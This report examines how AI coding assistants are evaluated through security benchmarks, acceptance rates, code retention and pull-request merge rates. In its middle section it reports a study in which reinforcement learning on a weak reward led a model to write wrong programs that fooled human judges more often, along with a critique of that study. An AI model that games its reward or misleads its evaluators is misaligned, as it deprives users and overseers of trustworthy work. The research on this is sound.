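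Since 2023, the share of code with valid syntax has risen from about 50% to more than 95%, while the share that passes the security scan has stayed between 45% and 55%. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average of 56% for July 2026. The top score in that round was GPT-5.5's 68%, slightly below the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini the previous October.

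An average near 50% might suggest that security is a coin toss, but the breakdown in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) is very uneven:

| Type of flaw | Security pass rate |
|---|---|
| Weak cryptographic algorithm | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in a visitor's browser) | 15% |
| Log injection (adding false entries to a program's log) | 12% |

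According to Veracode, models can learn to avoid the first two by recognizing a familiar pattern, as in the database example. Avoiding the other two requires following a user's input through the program to the place where it could do harm. Models that reason before answering did somewhat better overall, at 56% compared with 51%. Veracode gave the four types equal weight, so a test with more database queries would produce a much higher overall average.

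Veracode also compares security with syntax, but code with perfect syntax may still not work. Academic benchmarks that run the code allow a better comparison. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 186 feature requests from open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working solutions for 57% of the requests and secure ones for 11.8%. Adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the requests did not solve the problem. The test was hard by design, since human programmers had originally written vulnerable code for every request.

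The later Claude Opus 4.5 did better on BaxBench, a benchmark of server applications. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that 56% of the model's applications were both correct and secure. With a reminder about the relevant weaknesses, 81% worked and 69% were also secure, so about one application in eight worked but was insecure.

Agents can test their own work, but tests of normal behaviour don't reveal most security flaws. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, five times each, and asked it to check that its code compiled and behaved as specified. The code worked in 94.2% of runs and was secure in 87.1%. On six tasks, none of the five attempts produced code that both worked and was secure. A general instruction to write secure code raised the share of secure code to 91.2% but lowered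 the share that worked to 88.8%.

This gap is much smaller than the one Zhao and colleagues found. Some of the difference is probably real progress, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so it is impossible to say how much. The newer test also comes from researchers who were comparing Claude Code with their own system.

### Flaws in public repositories

Most files in ordinary projects offer fewer opportunities for security mistakes than these benchmarks. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files explicitly attributed to AI. The scan found at least one known type of weakness in 12.1% of the files, with the highest rates in Python.

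Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied whole pull requests by five coding agents, including Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. From 33,596 pull requests in fairly popular repositories, they selected 675 that dealt with security, such as fixes for known vulnerabilities. They scanned each project before and after the change with Semgrep, another static analysis tool. In 104 cases (15%), the agent introduced at least one new Semgrep finding.

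The total of 853 findings is a misleading measure of how widespread the problems were. More than a third concerned inefficient regular expressions, text-matching rules that can freeze a program on certain inputs. Almost all of those came from rejected Copilot pull requests, and one pull request in the study had 109 findings. Static analysis tools also raise false alarms. Sandoval and colleagues found such tools too unreliable for their C programs, so they read the code themselves.

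A flaw in a repository can also affect the next suggestion without any retraining. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which adding a secure or vulnerable function to the prompt changed the security of the completion. Sandoval and colleagues found in their logs that some students made a particular memory mistake before the assistant had suggested it, and that the assistant then suggested the same mistake. A developer who accepts one database query built by joining strings may therefore see more of them in the same file a few minutes later. Flaws can also reach later models through their training data, though that takes much longer.

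### Training can make wrong programs more convincing

Training on developers' reactions will make any flaws they overlook more common only if it rewards code that passes a quick check over code that is sound. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for ordinary errors, rather than security flaws, in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

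Wen and colleagues started with a small coding model and difficult programming problems. In a pilot study, people who judged the model's programs usually wrote two or three simple tests. The researchers did not have enough human ratings to train on, so they imitated this habit by giving the model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's judgements.

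Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that students approved rose by about 14 percentage points after the model was trained, although the share that were correct barely changed. Students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise was not due to carelessness. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that people look for. In one case, a wrong program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full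 set but failed the student's first test.

Rewarding the model for passing the full set of tests instead led it to produce more correct programs, and its incorrect ones misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward was the cause. Security flaws would be even harder to remove this way, because an insecure program can also pass the full set.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems with the experiment. It focuses on the other half of the experiment, in which a model answered questions about a story. The training software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question, and the model that assigned the rewards did not see the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults, switched to a newer model and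 had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the apparent cheating disappeared.

The programming half had a milder form of the same fault. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training or repeat the study with human judges. In another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied there that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and they stood by their claim.

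The programming result has therefore not been replicated, but it has not been refuted either, and the true effect may be smaller. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in real products that optimized for feedback from users rather than paid annotators. Acceptances are feedback from users, so the researchers' criticism is less reassuring about coding assistants than about RLHF in general.

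### How a small preference could grow

Selection alone can also make flaws more common, even if the model never learns to disguise them. Suppose 20% of an assistant's suggestions are flawed, and developers accept 36% of the flawed ones and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 suggestions:

| | Shown | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 200 | 72 |
| Sound | 800 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 312 |

Of the accepted code, 72/312, or 23%, is flawed. If the company trains the next model to reproduce the accepted code, about 23% of that model's suggestions will be flawed.

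The effect over several rounds is easier to calculate with odds, the number of flawed suggestions divided by the number of sound ones. The odds start at 200/800, or 0.25. Each round multiplies them by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, 36/30, or 1.2. After n rounds:

Odds = 0.25 × 1.2ⁿ

After five rounds, the odds that a suggestion is flawed are about 0.62, which means 38% of suggestions are flawed. Meanwhile, the overall acceptance rate rises from 31.2% to 32.3%, so the company's dashboard shows a small improvement.

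The result depends on the ratio between the acceptance rates for flawed and sound suggestions. If developers accept 30% of each, the flawed share stays at 20% however many rounds the company runs. If they accept 30% of flawed suggestions and 36% of sound ones, five rounds reduce the flawed share to 9%. Selection can help even if developers miss most flaws, as long as they reject flawed code slightly more often than sound code.

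Real training is less direct than copying accepted code, but it can also favor flawed suggestions. Under the simple version of Cursor's reward with a 25% threshold, a flawed suggestion in this example would earn 0.11 on average and a sound one 0.05. Adding security checks to the reward could make the sound suggestion score higher.

Developers could plausibly accept insecure code more often than secure code, or less often. Secure code can be longer, and it can seem broken when a developer tries it out. In the BaxBench experiment on security requirements, Claude wrote an application that required passwords of at least eight characters, and the application failed because the benchmark's test used "pass1". A developer testing with a short password might reject the same code. But a suggestion with a security flaw may also contain visible mistakes, and some developers recognize a dangerous query.

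No published study appears to measure this difference in a deployed assistant. An experiment by Sandoval and colleagues comes close. In their logs, students accepted 53 of the 230 suggestions that contained one type of memory mistake, or 23%. But the researchers do not give a comparable rate for sound suggestions, and one student received 69 of the 230.

The pull requests that Rabbi and colleagues studied allow a rough comparison at a later stage. Semgrep flagged 51 of the 354 merged requests (14%) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). Maintainers therefore merged 64% of the flagged requests they decided on and 61% of the others. The ratio of these rates is 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.87 to 1.24. That interval is compatible with no preference, a slight preference for sound code, or the 1.2 in the example. The changes also dealt with security, which maintainers may review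 more carefully than most.

A company that stores the text of its suggestions could measure the difference directly by scanning both accepted and rejected ones. With a perfectly accurate scanner and the rates in the example, about 3,000 suggestions would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real scanners make mistakes, so the company would need more suggestions, but a tool as widely used as Cursor's Tab shows far more than that every day.

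## Retention, churn and the cost of accepted code

Many ordinary faults in code appear within days or weeks, when a test fails or a customer complains, although an insecure line may cause no trouble for years. A company could therefore wait before scoring a suggestion and reward the model only if the code is still in place. Waiting catches some mistakes that developers miss when they accept a suggestion, but it also makes the score depend on things unrelated to the code's quality, such as a change of plan. Researchers disagree about whether AI-written code is less durable than human code.

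### How to tell whether code has stayed

An editor can track a suggestion character by character for a few minutes. Over days or weeks, researchers follow lines through the repository's history. Exact matching counts a line as retained only if a later version of the file contains identical text, so renaming a variable counts as removing the line. Fuzzy matching tolerates small differences, like the 33% edit distance that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. It would still count a line as retained after a change from `<` to `<=`, even though that change may fix a serious bug.

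Line numbers are unreliable for tracking code across commits because adding one line at the top of a file shifts all the others. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) used a Git command to find the last commit in which each line still existed. The study counted the next commit that touched the file as the one that modified or deleted the line.

The result also depends on how much weight each line gets. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 each add ten lines that nobody changes. Developers modified 91% of the code if every line counts equally, but only 1% if every pull request counts equally.

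### Why code stays or goes

Accepted code may stay in a codebase because it works, because nobody has checked it, or because other code now depends on it. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for delivering the improvement, and three helped less than claimed. The other nine had no significant benefit or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs the tests did not cover. A retention check would count the nine ineffective changes as successes until somebody measured them.

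Developers may also delete sound code because a company drops a feature or redesigns a product. Rahman and colleagues used commit messages to classify why developers had modified agent-written code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of these commits, while new features and other improvements made up 38.3%. The figures for human-written code were similar, at 32.5% and 35.4%. A reward that treated every modification as a failure would often penalize the model for code that had worked as intended.

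### GitClear's yearly reports

The best-known figures on churn come from GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring software development. *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024) analyzed 153 million changed lines of code from 2020 to 2023. According to DevClass, two-thirds of the lines came from companies that had agreed to share anonymized data and the rest from open-source projects.

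GitClear counts a pushed line as churn if somebody reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. It also tracks moved lines, which often indicate that developers are reorganizing code for reuse, and lines pasted into several places in the same commit.

| Year | Churn | Moved | Copied and pasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.3% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| 2021 | 3.6% | 24.8% | 8.4% |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 20.5% | 9.4% |
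| 2023 | 5.5% | 16.9% | 10.5% |

The report also projects 7.1% churn for 2024, a figure GPT-4 produced by fitting a curve to the earlier years. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines and through the end of 2024, when copied lines outnumbered moved ones for the first time. *The hidden costs of coding with generative AI* (2026) reports that, in GitClear's data, churn doubled and duplicated blocks increased eightfold from 2020 to 2024.

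LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes GitClear's latest analysis, which covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. Duplication rose by 81% and moved code fell by 70%. Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74%, and code that hides errors without fixing their cause became 47% more common. Churn increased "only somewhat", according to William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, so the main concern has shifted from rapid rewriting to code that developers duplicate or neglect.

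GitClear has a commercial interest in persuading managers to measure code quality. A more serious problem is that its yearly reports compare one year with another, rather than comparing developers who use AI with those who don't. Harding and Kloster report a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but they assumed usage of 0% in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023. Almost anything that grew over those three years would have correlated strongly with churn.

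The time window can also distort the trend. A developer who rewrites a function three times before pushing it creates no churn, while one who pushes every attempt does. If AI tools encourage people to push early drafts, churn will rise even if they rewrite no more than before.

Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, compared users with non-users, using data on 2,172 developer-weeks from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code. Regular users churned 87 lines a week and non-users churned 9, a ratio of 9.4 before rounding. Regular users also produced 4.2 times as much output, so they churned about 2.2 times as much code per unit of output.

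These groups differed in more than their use of AI. Regular users produced only about 25% more than they had a year earlier, which suggests that most of the gap in output came from differences between the people using the tools and those who weren't. Harding thinks heavy users are more likely to be senior engineers or work at startups. Such people may also have churned more code before they had AI.

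### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in two groups. If projects that adopt Cursor go from 100 warnings to 150 while similar projects that don't go from 100 to 120, the method attributes 30 of the extra warnings to Cursor. This is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without Cursor. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups' trends before adoption.

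One study matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file by March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Adoption increased lines added by 29% on average. Warnings from a static analysis tool rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a measure of how difficult the code is to understand, rose by 42%. Commits rose by only 3%, which was not statistically significant.

The gain in speed was also brief. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the increase disappeared after the second month, while warnings and complexity stayed high. A retention score would count the complex code as a success if nobody simplified it.

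Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. In a second model that accounted for project size, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%. This model also suggests that complexity slows later work. But complexity would have to at least triple to cancel out the gain from Cursor, so it can't fully explain why that gain disappeared. He and colleagues suspect that some developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. A settings file is evidence that somebody tried the tool, but it doesn't record how long they kept using it.

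He and colleagues estimated that duplication rose by 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2% to 17%. GitClear found much larger increases, but it looks at recent changes, while He and colleagues looked at the whole codebase. If new code makes up a tenth of a project and contains 81% more duplication than the old code, duplication across the project rises by only about 8%. The two studies also define a duplicate differently, so neither result rules out the other.

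### Following lines after the merge

The conflict over churn is harder to resolve. Rahman and colleagues followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. They compared agent-written and human code within the same project and gave every pull request equal weight. Their main measure was the hazard ratio, which is the rate at which developers modify surviving agent-written lines divided by the rate for surviving human lines. A ratio of 0.8 means the rate is 20% lower for agent-written lines.

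Over the whole period, the ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.93. By the end, developers had modified 28.0% of the agent-written lines and 34.5% of the human ones. The difference took months to appear:

| Time since merge | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 14 days | 1.01 | 0.83–1.23 |
| 14 to 90 days | 0.85 | 0.72–1.01 |
| After 90 days | 0.65 | 0.53–0.80 |

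Developers modified 9.6% of human-written lines within two weeks, the window GitClear uses for churn. They modified 12.0% of lines written by Devin, which its maker markets as an autonomous engineer, and 8.3% of lines written by the other agents, mostly Copilot and Codex. These results don't support the idea that developers soon discard agent-written code.

GitClear's figures could still be right for the code it studied, much of which belongs to private companies. GitClear also measures churn from when a developer pushes the code, which can be before review, while Rahman and colleagues measured from the merge. If developers rewrite AI code heavily during review and then leave it alone, GitClear's churn figure will be high even though the merged code lasts.

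The apparent advantage of agent-written code is also uncertain. When Rahman and colleagues counted every line equally, so that a few huge pull requests dominated, the ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. Supervised agents' pull requests tended to be more recent than human ones. When only code merged into the same project in the same month was compared, the ratio for those agents was 0.96, with a wide margin of error.

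In their follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how much such choices matter. The choices rarely changed the direction of the result for the supervised agents, but Devin's results were much less stable. When the researchers compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions showed developers modifying Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three did after they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. This correction matters because a single commit that reformats a project can modify thousands of lines.

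The follow-up also describes studies by other teams that reached different conclusions. Popescu and colleagues checked lines after three days, one week and three weeks, and found that human code lasted slightly longer than code from any agent they studied. Xia and Miller followed code for up to a year and found no significant difference in overall survival, but agent-written code needed bug fixes more often (hazard ratio 1.49). When Rahman and colleagues repeated that analysis on their own data, the result for bug fixes depended on how they classified the commits.

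### Delivery speed and stability

A faulty change can also cause problems even if nobody removes it, for example if the team fixes an outage by editing a different file. DORA, a research team at Google, surveys software professionals about how their organizations release software. It studies throughput, which reflects how quickly and often changes reach users, and instability, which reflects how often those changes cause failures or need unplanned repairs.

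*The hidden costs of coding with generative AI* reports that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability in DORA's 2024 survey. De Moor and colleagues cite a later large survey, apparently DORA's from 2025, as showing 5% higher throughput and 10% higher instability. GitClear lists DORA's 2025 estimate for instability as 0.1, so these figures may be statistical effect sizes rather than percentages.

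A survey correlation like DORA's cannot establish LeadDev's claim that additional AI use "creates" instability. Teams that adopt AI quickly may already have been quick to release risky changes. DORA's results are still consistent with those of He and colleagues, whose study had a stronger design and found more code and more potential problems.

### Equal acceptance, unequal repairs

Suppose a company tests two assistants, C and D, and developers accept 300 of the 1,000 suggestions each one shows. Each accepted suggestion saves two minutes of writing, and each suggestion, accepted or not, takes six seconds to read. After 30 days, 90% of C's accepted suggestions are still in place, compared with 80% of D's. C's mistakes are subtle and take 20 minutes each to find and repair, while D's are obvious and take five.

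| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 30% |
| Accepted suggestions | 300 | 300 |
| Still in place after 30 days | 270 | 240 |
| Writing time saved | 600 min | 600 min |
| Reading time | 100 min | 100 min |
| Repair time | 30 × 20 = 600 min | 60 × 5 = 300 min |
| Net time saved | −100 min | 200 min |

The acceptance rate shows no difference, and retention favours C, but D saves the developers five hours more. With equal acceptance and equal savings in writing time, the better assistant is the one with the lower repair cost per accepted suggestion:

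Repair cost = (1 − retention) × average repair time

The expected repair time is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes for C and 0.2 × 5 = 1 minute for D. If C's mistakes also took five minutes each to repair, C would save 350 minutes and choosing by retention would lead to the right assistant.

Like telemetry, commits don't record repair time. Productivity trials usually stop measuring once a task is complete, so they miss later repairs. Agents may also reduce the effort repairs take. The follow-up by Rahman and colleagues cites a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which agent-written pull requests had 62% higher odds of needing a fix within 30 days, but the agent that wrote the code also made about 70% of the fixes. Other studies, including Rahman and colleagues' own, found that people did most of the later work on agent-written code.

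### What a company gives up by waiting

Even if a later score reflects code quality better, it is harder to use for training. A company gets a response to nearly every suggestion within seconds, but only accepted suggestions can have a retention score. Measuring retention after 30 days means tracking the code through commits, merges and other people's edits, and some of it will drop out of the data. Most of the code may also get the same score, since about 90% of merged lines in Rahman and colleagues' data were unchanged after two weeks. Waiting longer would reveal more changes, as the median time to modification was 40 days for the lines that developers modified.

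Retention also makes credit harder to assign. If a team deletes a 300-line file, every suggestion in it gets a negative score, whether or not it contained a mistake. The code's location can matter more than its contents. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which agent-written files developers would later modify. Given one file that was later modified and one that was not, a simple model based on file size and recent changes scored the modified file higher 78% of the time. The best model based on the code's contents did so 70% of the time. A model trained on raw retention could therefore receive higher rewards for working on parts of a project that rarely change. The same bias could distort Cursor's edit-persistence measure for its agent.

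A 30-day score also comes from an old version of the model, so it isn't on-policy data. Engineers can partly correct for this by giving each example this weight:

Weight = probability under the current model / probability under the old model

If the old model made a certain suggestion 10% of the time and the current one makes it 2% of the time, each old example of it gets a weight of 0.2. The correction works poorly when a suggestion has become more likely. If the probability has risen from 0.1% to 10%, each old example gets a weight of 100, and a few users' decisions can dominate the update. Old data also contains no examples of suggestions that only the new model would make.

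Delayed results are easier to use for choosing between models than for updating one. A company could run an A/B test for a month, then compare retention and repair work. The comparison needs only a reliable average for each version, so the company doesn't have to trace each repair to a particular suggestion. But it would have to keep both versions unchanged for the month, and it might have a newer model to test by the end.

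## How often agent-written pull requests are merged, and why

The merge rate for coding agents' pull requests depends heavily on which project receives each request and who has permission to merge it. Maintainers can run the whole change before deciding, which could make merge rate a better guide to quality than acceptance rate, but they often leave no sign of having checked the code. They often decide within hours, long before a 30-day retention check could finish.

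### The AIDev dataset

Most studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a dataset of public activity on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced it in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, with pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. They found these pull requests by searching for traces that each agent leaves. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names at the start of the name of the branch, the separate line of development that holds the change. Devin has its own GitHub account, and Claude Code adds "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the description. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a version of the dataset twice as large. Version 4, which Qi and colleagues used, adds Google's agent Jules.

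| Version | Data up to | Pull requests | In popular repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | June 22, 2025 | 456,535 | 7,122 (at least 500 stars) |
| 2026 paper | August 1, 2025 | 932,791 | 33,596 (over 100 stars) |
| Version 4 | October 24, 2025 | 2.7 million | 71,677 (over 100 stars) |

Researchers mostly study popular repositories because the AIDev dataset provides reviews and comments only for those. These repositories account for less than 3% of the pull requests in version 4 of the dataset.

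The search also misses work that carries no obvious trace. The 2025 version contains 411,621 requests from Codex and only 1,509 from Claude Code, which developers mainly ran on their own computers. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) also looked for signs of agents in individual commits, using 349,156 requests that change infrastructure code, which sets up servers and networks. For every request that openly came from an agent, they found 2.6 "silent" ones, which contained an agent's commits but usually came from a developer's account.

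### Merge rates by agent

*Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) calculates merge rates for the popular repositories in version 4 by dividing merged requests by all opened requests, as Li and colleagues did. Two other studies counted only requests that had been merged or rejected. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers such requests with at least one human comment, in repositories with at least 500 stars. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 489 popular Python projects.

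| Agent | Li, of opened | Yu, of opened | Peralta, of decided | Mazloomzadeh, of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65% of 2,686 | 83% of 35,521 | 71% of 3,989 | 90% of 6,057 |
| Claude Code | 52% of 101 | 65% of 1,942 | 61% of 213 | 76% of 219 |
| Cursor | 51% of 144 | 52% of 4,059 | 71% of 788 | 54% of 541 |
| Copilot | 38% of 1,462 | 51% of 23,496 | 59% of 1,429 | 69% of 1,259 |
| Devin | 49% of 2,729 | 55% of 6,172 | 54% of 3,380 | 38% of 1,355 |
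| Jules | – | 58% of 487 | – | – |
| All | 53% of 7,122 | 68% of 71,677 | 63% of 9,799 | 77% of 9,428 |

Codex comes first or ties for first in every column, but the order of the other agents varies. The overall rate also depends on the mix of agents, since Codex opened half of the pull requests Yu and colleagues studied.

Whether open pull requests are counted can change which agent has the higher merge rate. In Li and colleagues' data, 49% of all Devin's pull requests were merged, compared with 38% of Copilot's. But 30% of Copilot's were still open, compared with 3% of Devin's. Among pull requests that had been either merged or closed, Copilot had the higher merge rate, 54% to Devin's 50%.

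### Agents compared with people

In the same repositories, maintainers merged 76.8% of people's pull requests, a higher rate than for any agent. For documentation, however, they merged 88.6% of Codex's requests, 85.7% of Claude Code's and 76.5% of people's, though Claude Code's figure comes from only 14 requests. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a closer comparison by Watanabe and colleagues, who matched Claude Code's requests with human ones from the same authors and projects. Maintainers merged Claude Code's less often, and when they gave a reason for rejecting one, it usually concerned the project's context.

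Barrak and colleagues used data from January 2025 to May 2026, which include newer agents. They apparently calculated merge rates as a share of all pull requests opened.

| Author of the request | Requests | Merge rate | Difference from people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 78.9% | – |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

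The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the month and the type of infrastructure tool. Silent agents have the highest overall rate because developers tend to use them in repositories that merge a larger share of everyone's pull requests. In those repositories, maintainers merged 86.2% of human requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. Amplifying reported a 91.4% rate for Claude Code in late 2026 but gave no human rate for the same repositories, so its figure can't show whether maintainers were merging Claude Code's requests more often than people's.

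Some of the gap in merge rates between agents and people comes from who has permission to merge. Qi and colleagues compared pull requests in five repositories and found that 41% of 1,059 agent requests, almost all from Devin, were merged, compared with 80% of 953 human ones. Among requests approved by someone other than the author, the rates were 95% for agents and 96% for people. Without that approval, 12% of agent requests and 61% of human ones were merged, mostly because the human authors merged their own work. If only merges by someone other than the author count, the rates are 39% for agents and 35% for people.

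Agents also had more trouble getting approval. In crewAI, an open-source project for building AI agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it described as redundant. Nobody approved the request, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

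### What lies behind a rejection or a merge

Peralta and colleagues examined 717 requests by hand, including the comments, test results and later commits. They sorted the 353 rejections into three groups:

| Reason | Share | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear failure by the agent | 35.7% | Tests fail, or a reviewer reports that the change doesn't work |
| Workflow | 31.2% | The request is a duplicate, outdated, inactive or only a trial |
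| No visible reason | 33.1% | Somebody closed it without comment |

Maintainers rejected 29% of Codex's decided pull requests and 46% of Devin's. Clear failures made up 47.8% of Codex's rejections and 24.2% of Devin's, so they account for about 14% of all Codex's decided pull requests (0.29 × 0.478) and 11% of Devin's (0.46 × 0.242). If every unexplained rejection was also a failure, the figures rise to 24% and 25%. The samples are too small to show which agent failed less often, and the 17-point gap in merge rates does not reliably indicate the gap in failure rates.

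Some rejections are automatic rather than a person's decision. In Qi and colleagues' study of changes meant to make software faster, Devin closed 37 of its 101 rejected pull requests with an automatic message about inactivity.

The merged requests also contain little evidence of review. In 79.1% of the 364 that Peralta and colleagues inspected, no reviewer's comments led to a revision and no reviewer added commits. The agent revised its work after feedback in 7.7% of cases, and reviewers added their own commits in another 7.7%, often to supply missing tests or follow the project's conventions. The remaining 5.5% were unclear. Reviewers prompted a revision or added commits in 59% of Copilot's merged requests and 23% of Devin's, but in only one of Codex's 167.

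A merge without feedback may mean that the code was right the first time or that nobody looked closely. Li and colleagues found that half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged within 18 minutes, compared with 3.9 hours for people's. But people's pull requests went without formal review even more often than agents' did in the same data, at 75% compared with 58%.

A quick merge can let through code that does nothing useful. Qi and colleagues describe an example from wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio. Codex wrote a 19-line change to store frequency data so that the program wouldn't recalculate it whenever a user zoomed in. The project's owner merged the change after four minutes without comment. The new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so the program still recalculates the data.

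### The influence of a repository's history

Qi and colleagues studied 1,105 agent-written performance fixes with known decisions, and maintainers had merged 57% of them. The best predictor of whether a fix was merged was the share of earlier pull requests from any agent that the repository's maintainers had already merged when the fix arrived.

| Earlier agent requests merged | Number of fixes | Share of fixes merged |
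|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 165 | 33% |
| 40% to 91% | 521 | 57% |
| Over 91% | 255 | 84% |

Evidence about the fix itself mattered much less. The merge rate was 55% for fixes that changed tests and 58% for those that did not. A speed measurement in the description made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the agent and the repository's history.

Owners who merge nearly everything may also choose suitable tasks and write better instructions, so this pattern doesn't prove that maintainers ignore the code. The researchers gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, from the same agent and repository, and hid the outcomes. The model preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs. Merged fixes more often replaced existing code instead of adding to it, with deletions making up 26% of their changed lines, compared with 15% for rejected fixes. Maintainers may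 therefore be responding to simplicity, which is easier to see than a gain in speed.

Few reviewers seem to have checked whether the fixes they rejected made the code faster, since they asked for a measurement in only 3% of rejections. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 23 rejected fixes that claimed a measured improvement, only six delivered at least half of the claimed improvement, so many of these fixes deserved rejection whether or not anyone had tested them. The team tested merged fixes by a stricter method, so comparing merged and rejected fixes can't show how well maintainers tell good fixes from bad ones.

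### Change size and reviewer engagement

Farrag cites research by Destefanis and colleagues in which every agent's larger changes were less likely to be merged. Among the performance fixes, merged requests had a median of 90 changed lines and rejected ones had 159, but when Qi and colleagues compared requests within each agent, they found a clear difference only for Copilot. A large change has more places for a mistake and takes longer to review, so even a consistent size effect would not show whether maintainers were reacting to the quality of the code or the effort of reviewing it. This is a particular problem for agents, whose infrastructure requests were about four times as long as people's in Barrak and colleagues' data.

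Reviewer engagement is even harder to interpret. Nachuma and Zibran, whom Farrag also cites, found that it was the strongest correlate of merging. But reviewers may spend more time on requests they already want, and approval is often the last step before a merge. Qi and colleagues found that someone other than the author had approved 28% of the merged performance fixes and 1% of the rejected ones. When they counted any outside review or comment, the shares were 40% and 38%.

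Human review also varies by agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that Copilot's pull requests received the most human reviews and requests for changes, while Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours.

### How the better agent can have the lower rate

Suppose two agents each open 1,000 pull requests. Some go to projects whose owners run the agent and merge its work themselves, and the rest go to projects where other people review every request.

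| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Merged in owner-run projects | 810 of 900 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Merged in reviewed projects | 40 of 100 (40%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Merged overall | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

Agent F has a higher merge rate than Agent E in both kinds of project but a much lower overall rate, because most of its requests go through outside review. If each agent had sent half of its requests to each kind of project, F's overall rate would be 72.5% and E's would be 65%. A company that chose or trained agents by their raw merge rates would favour E.

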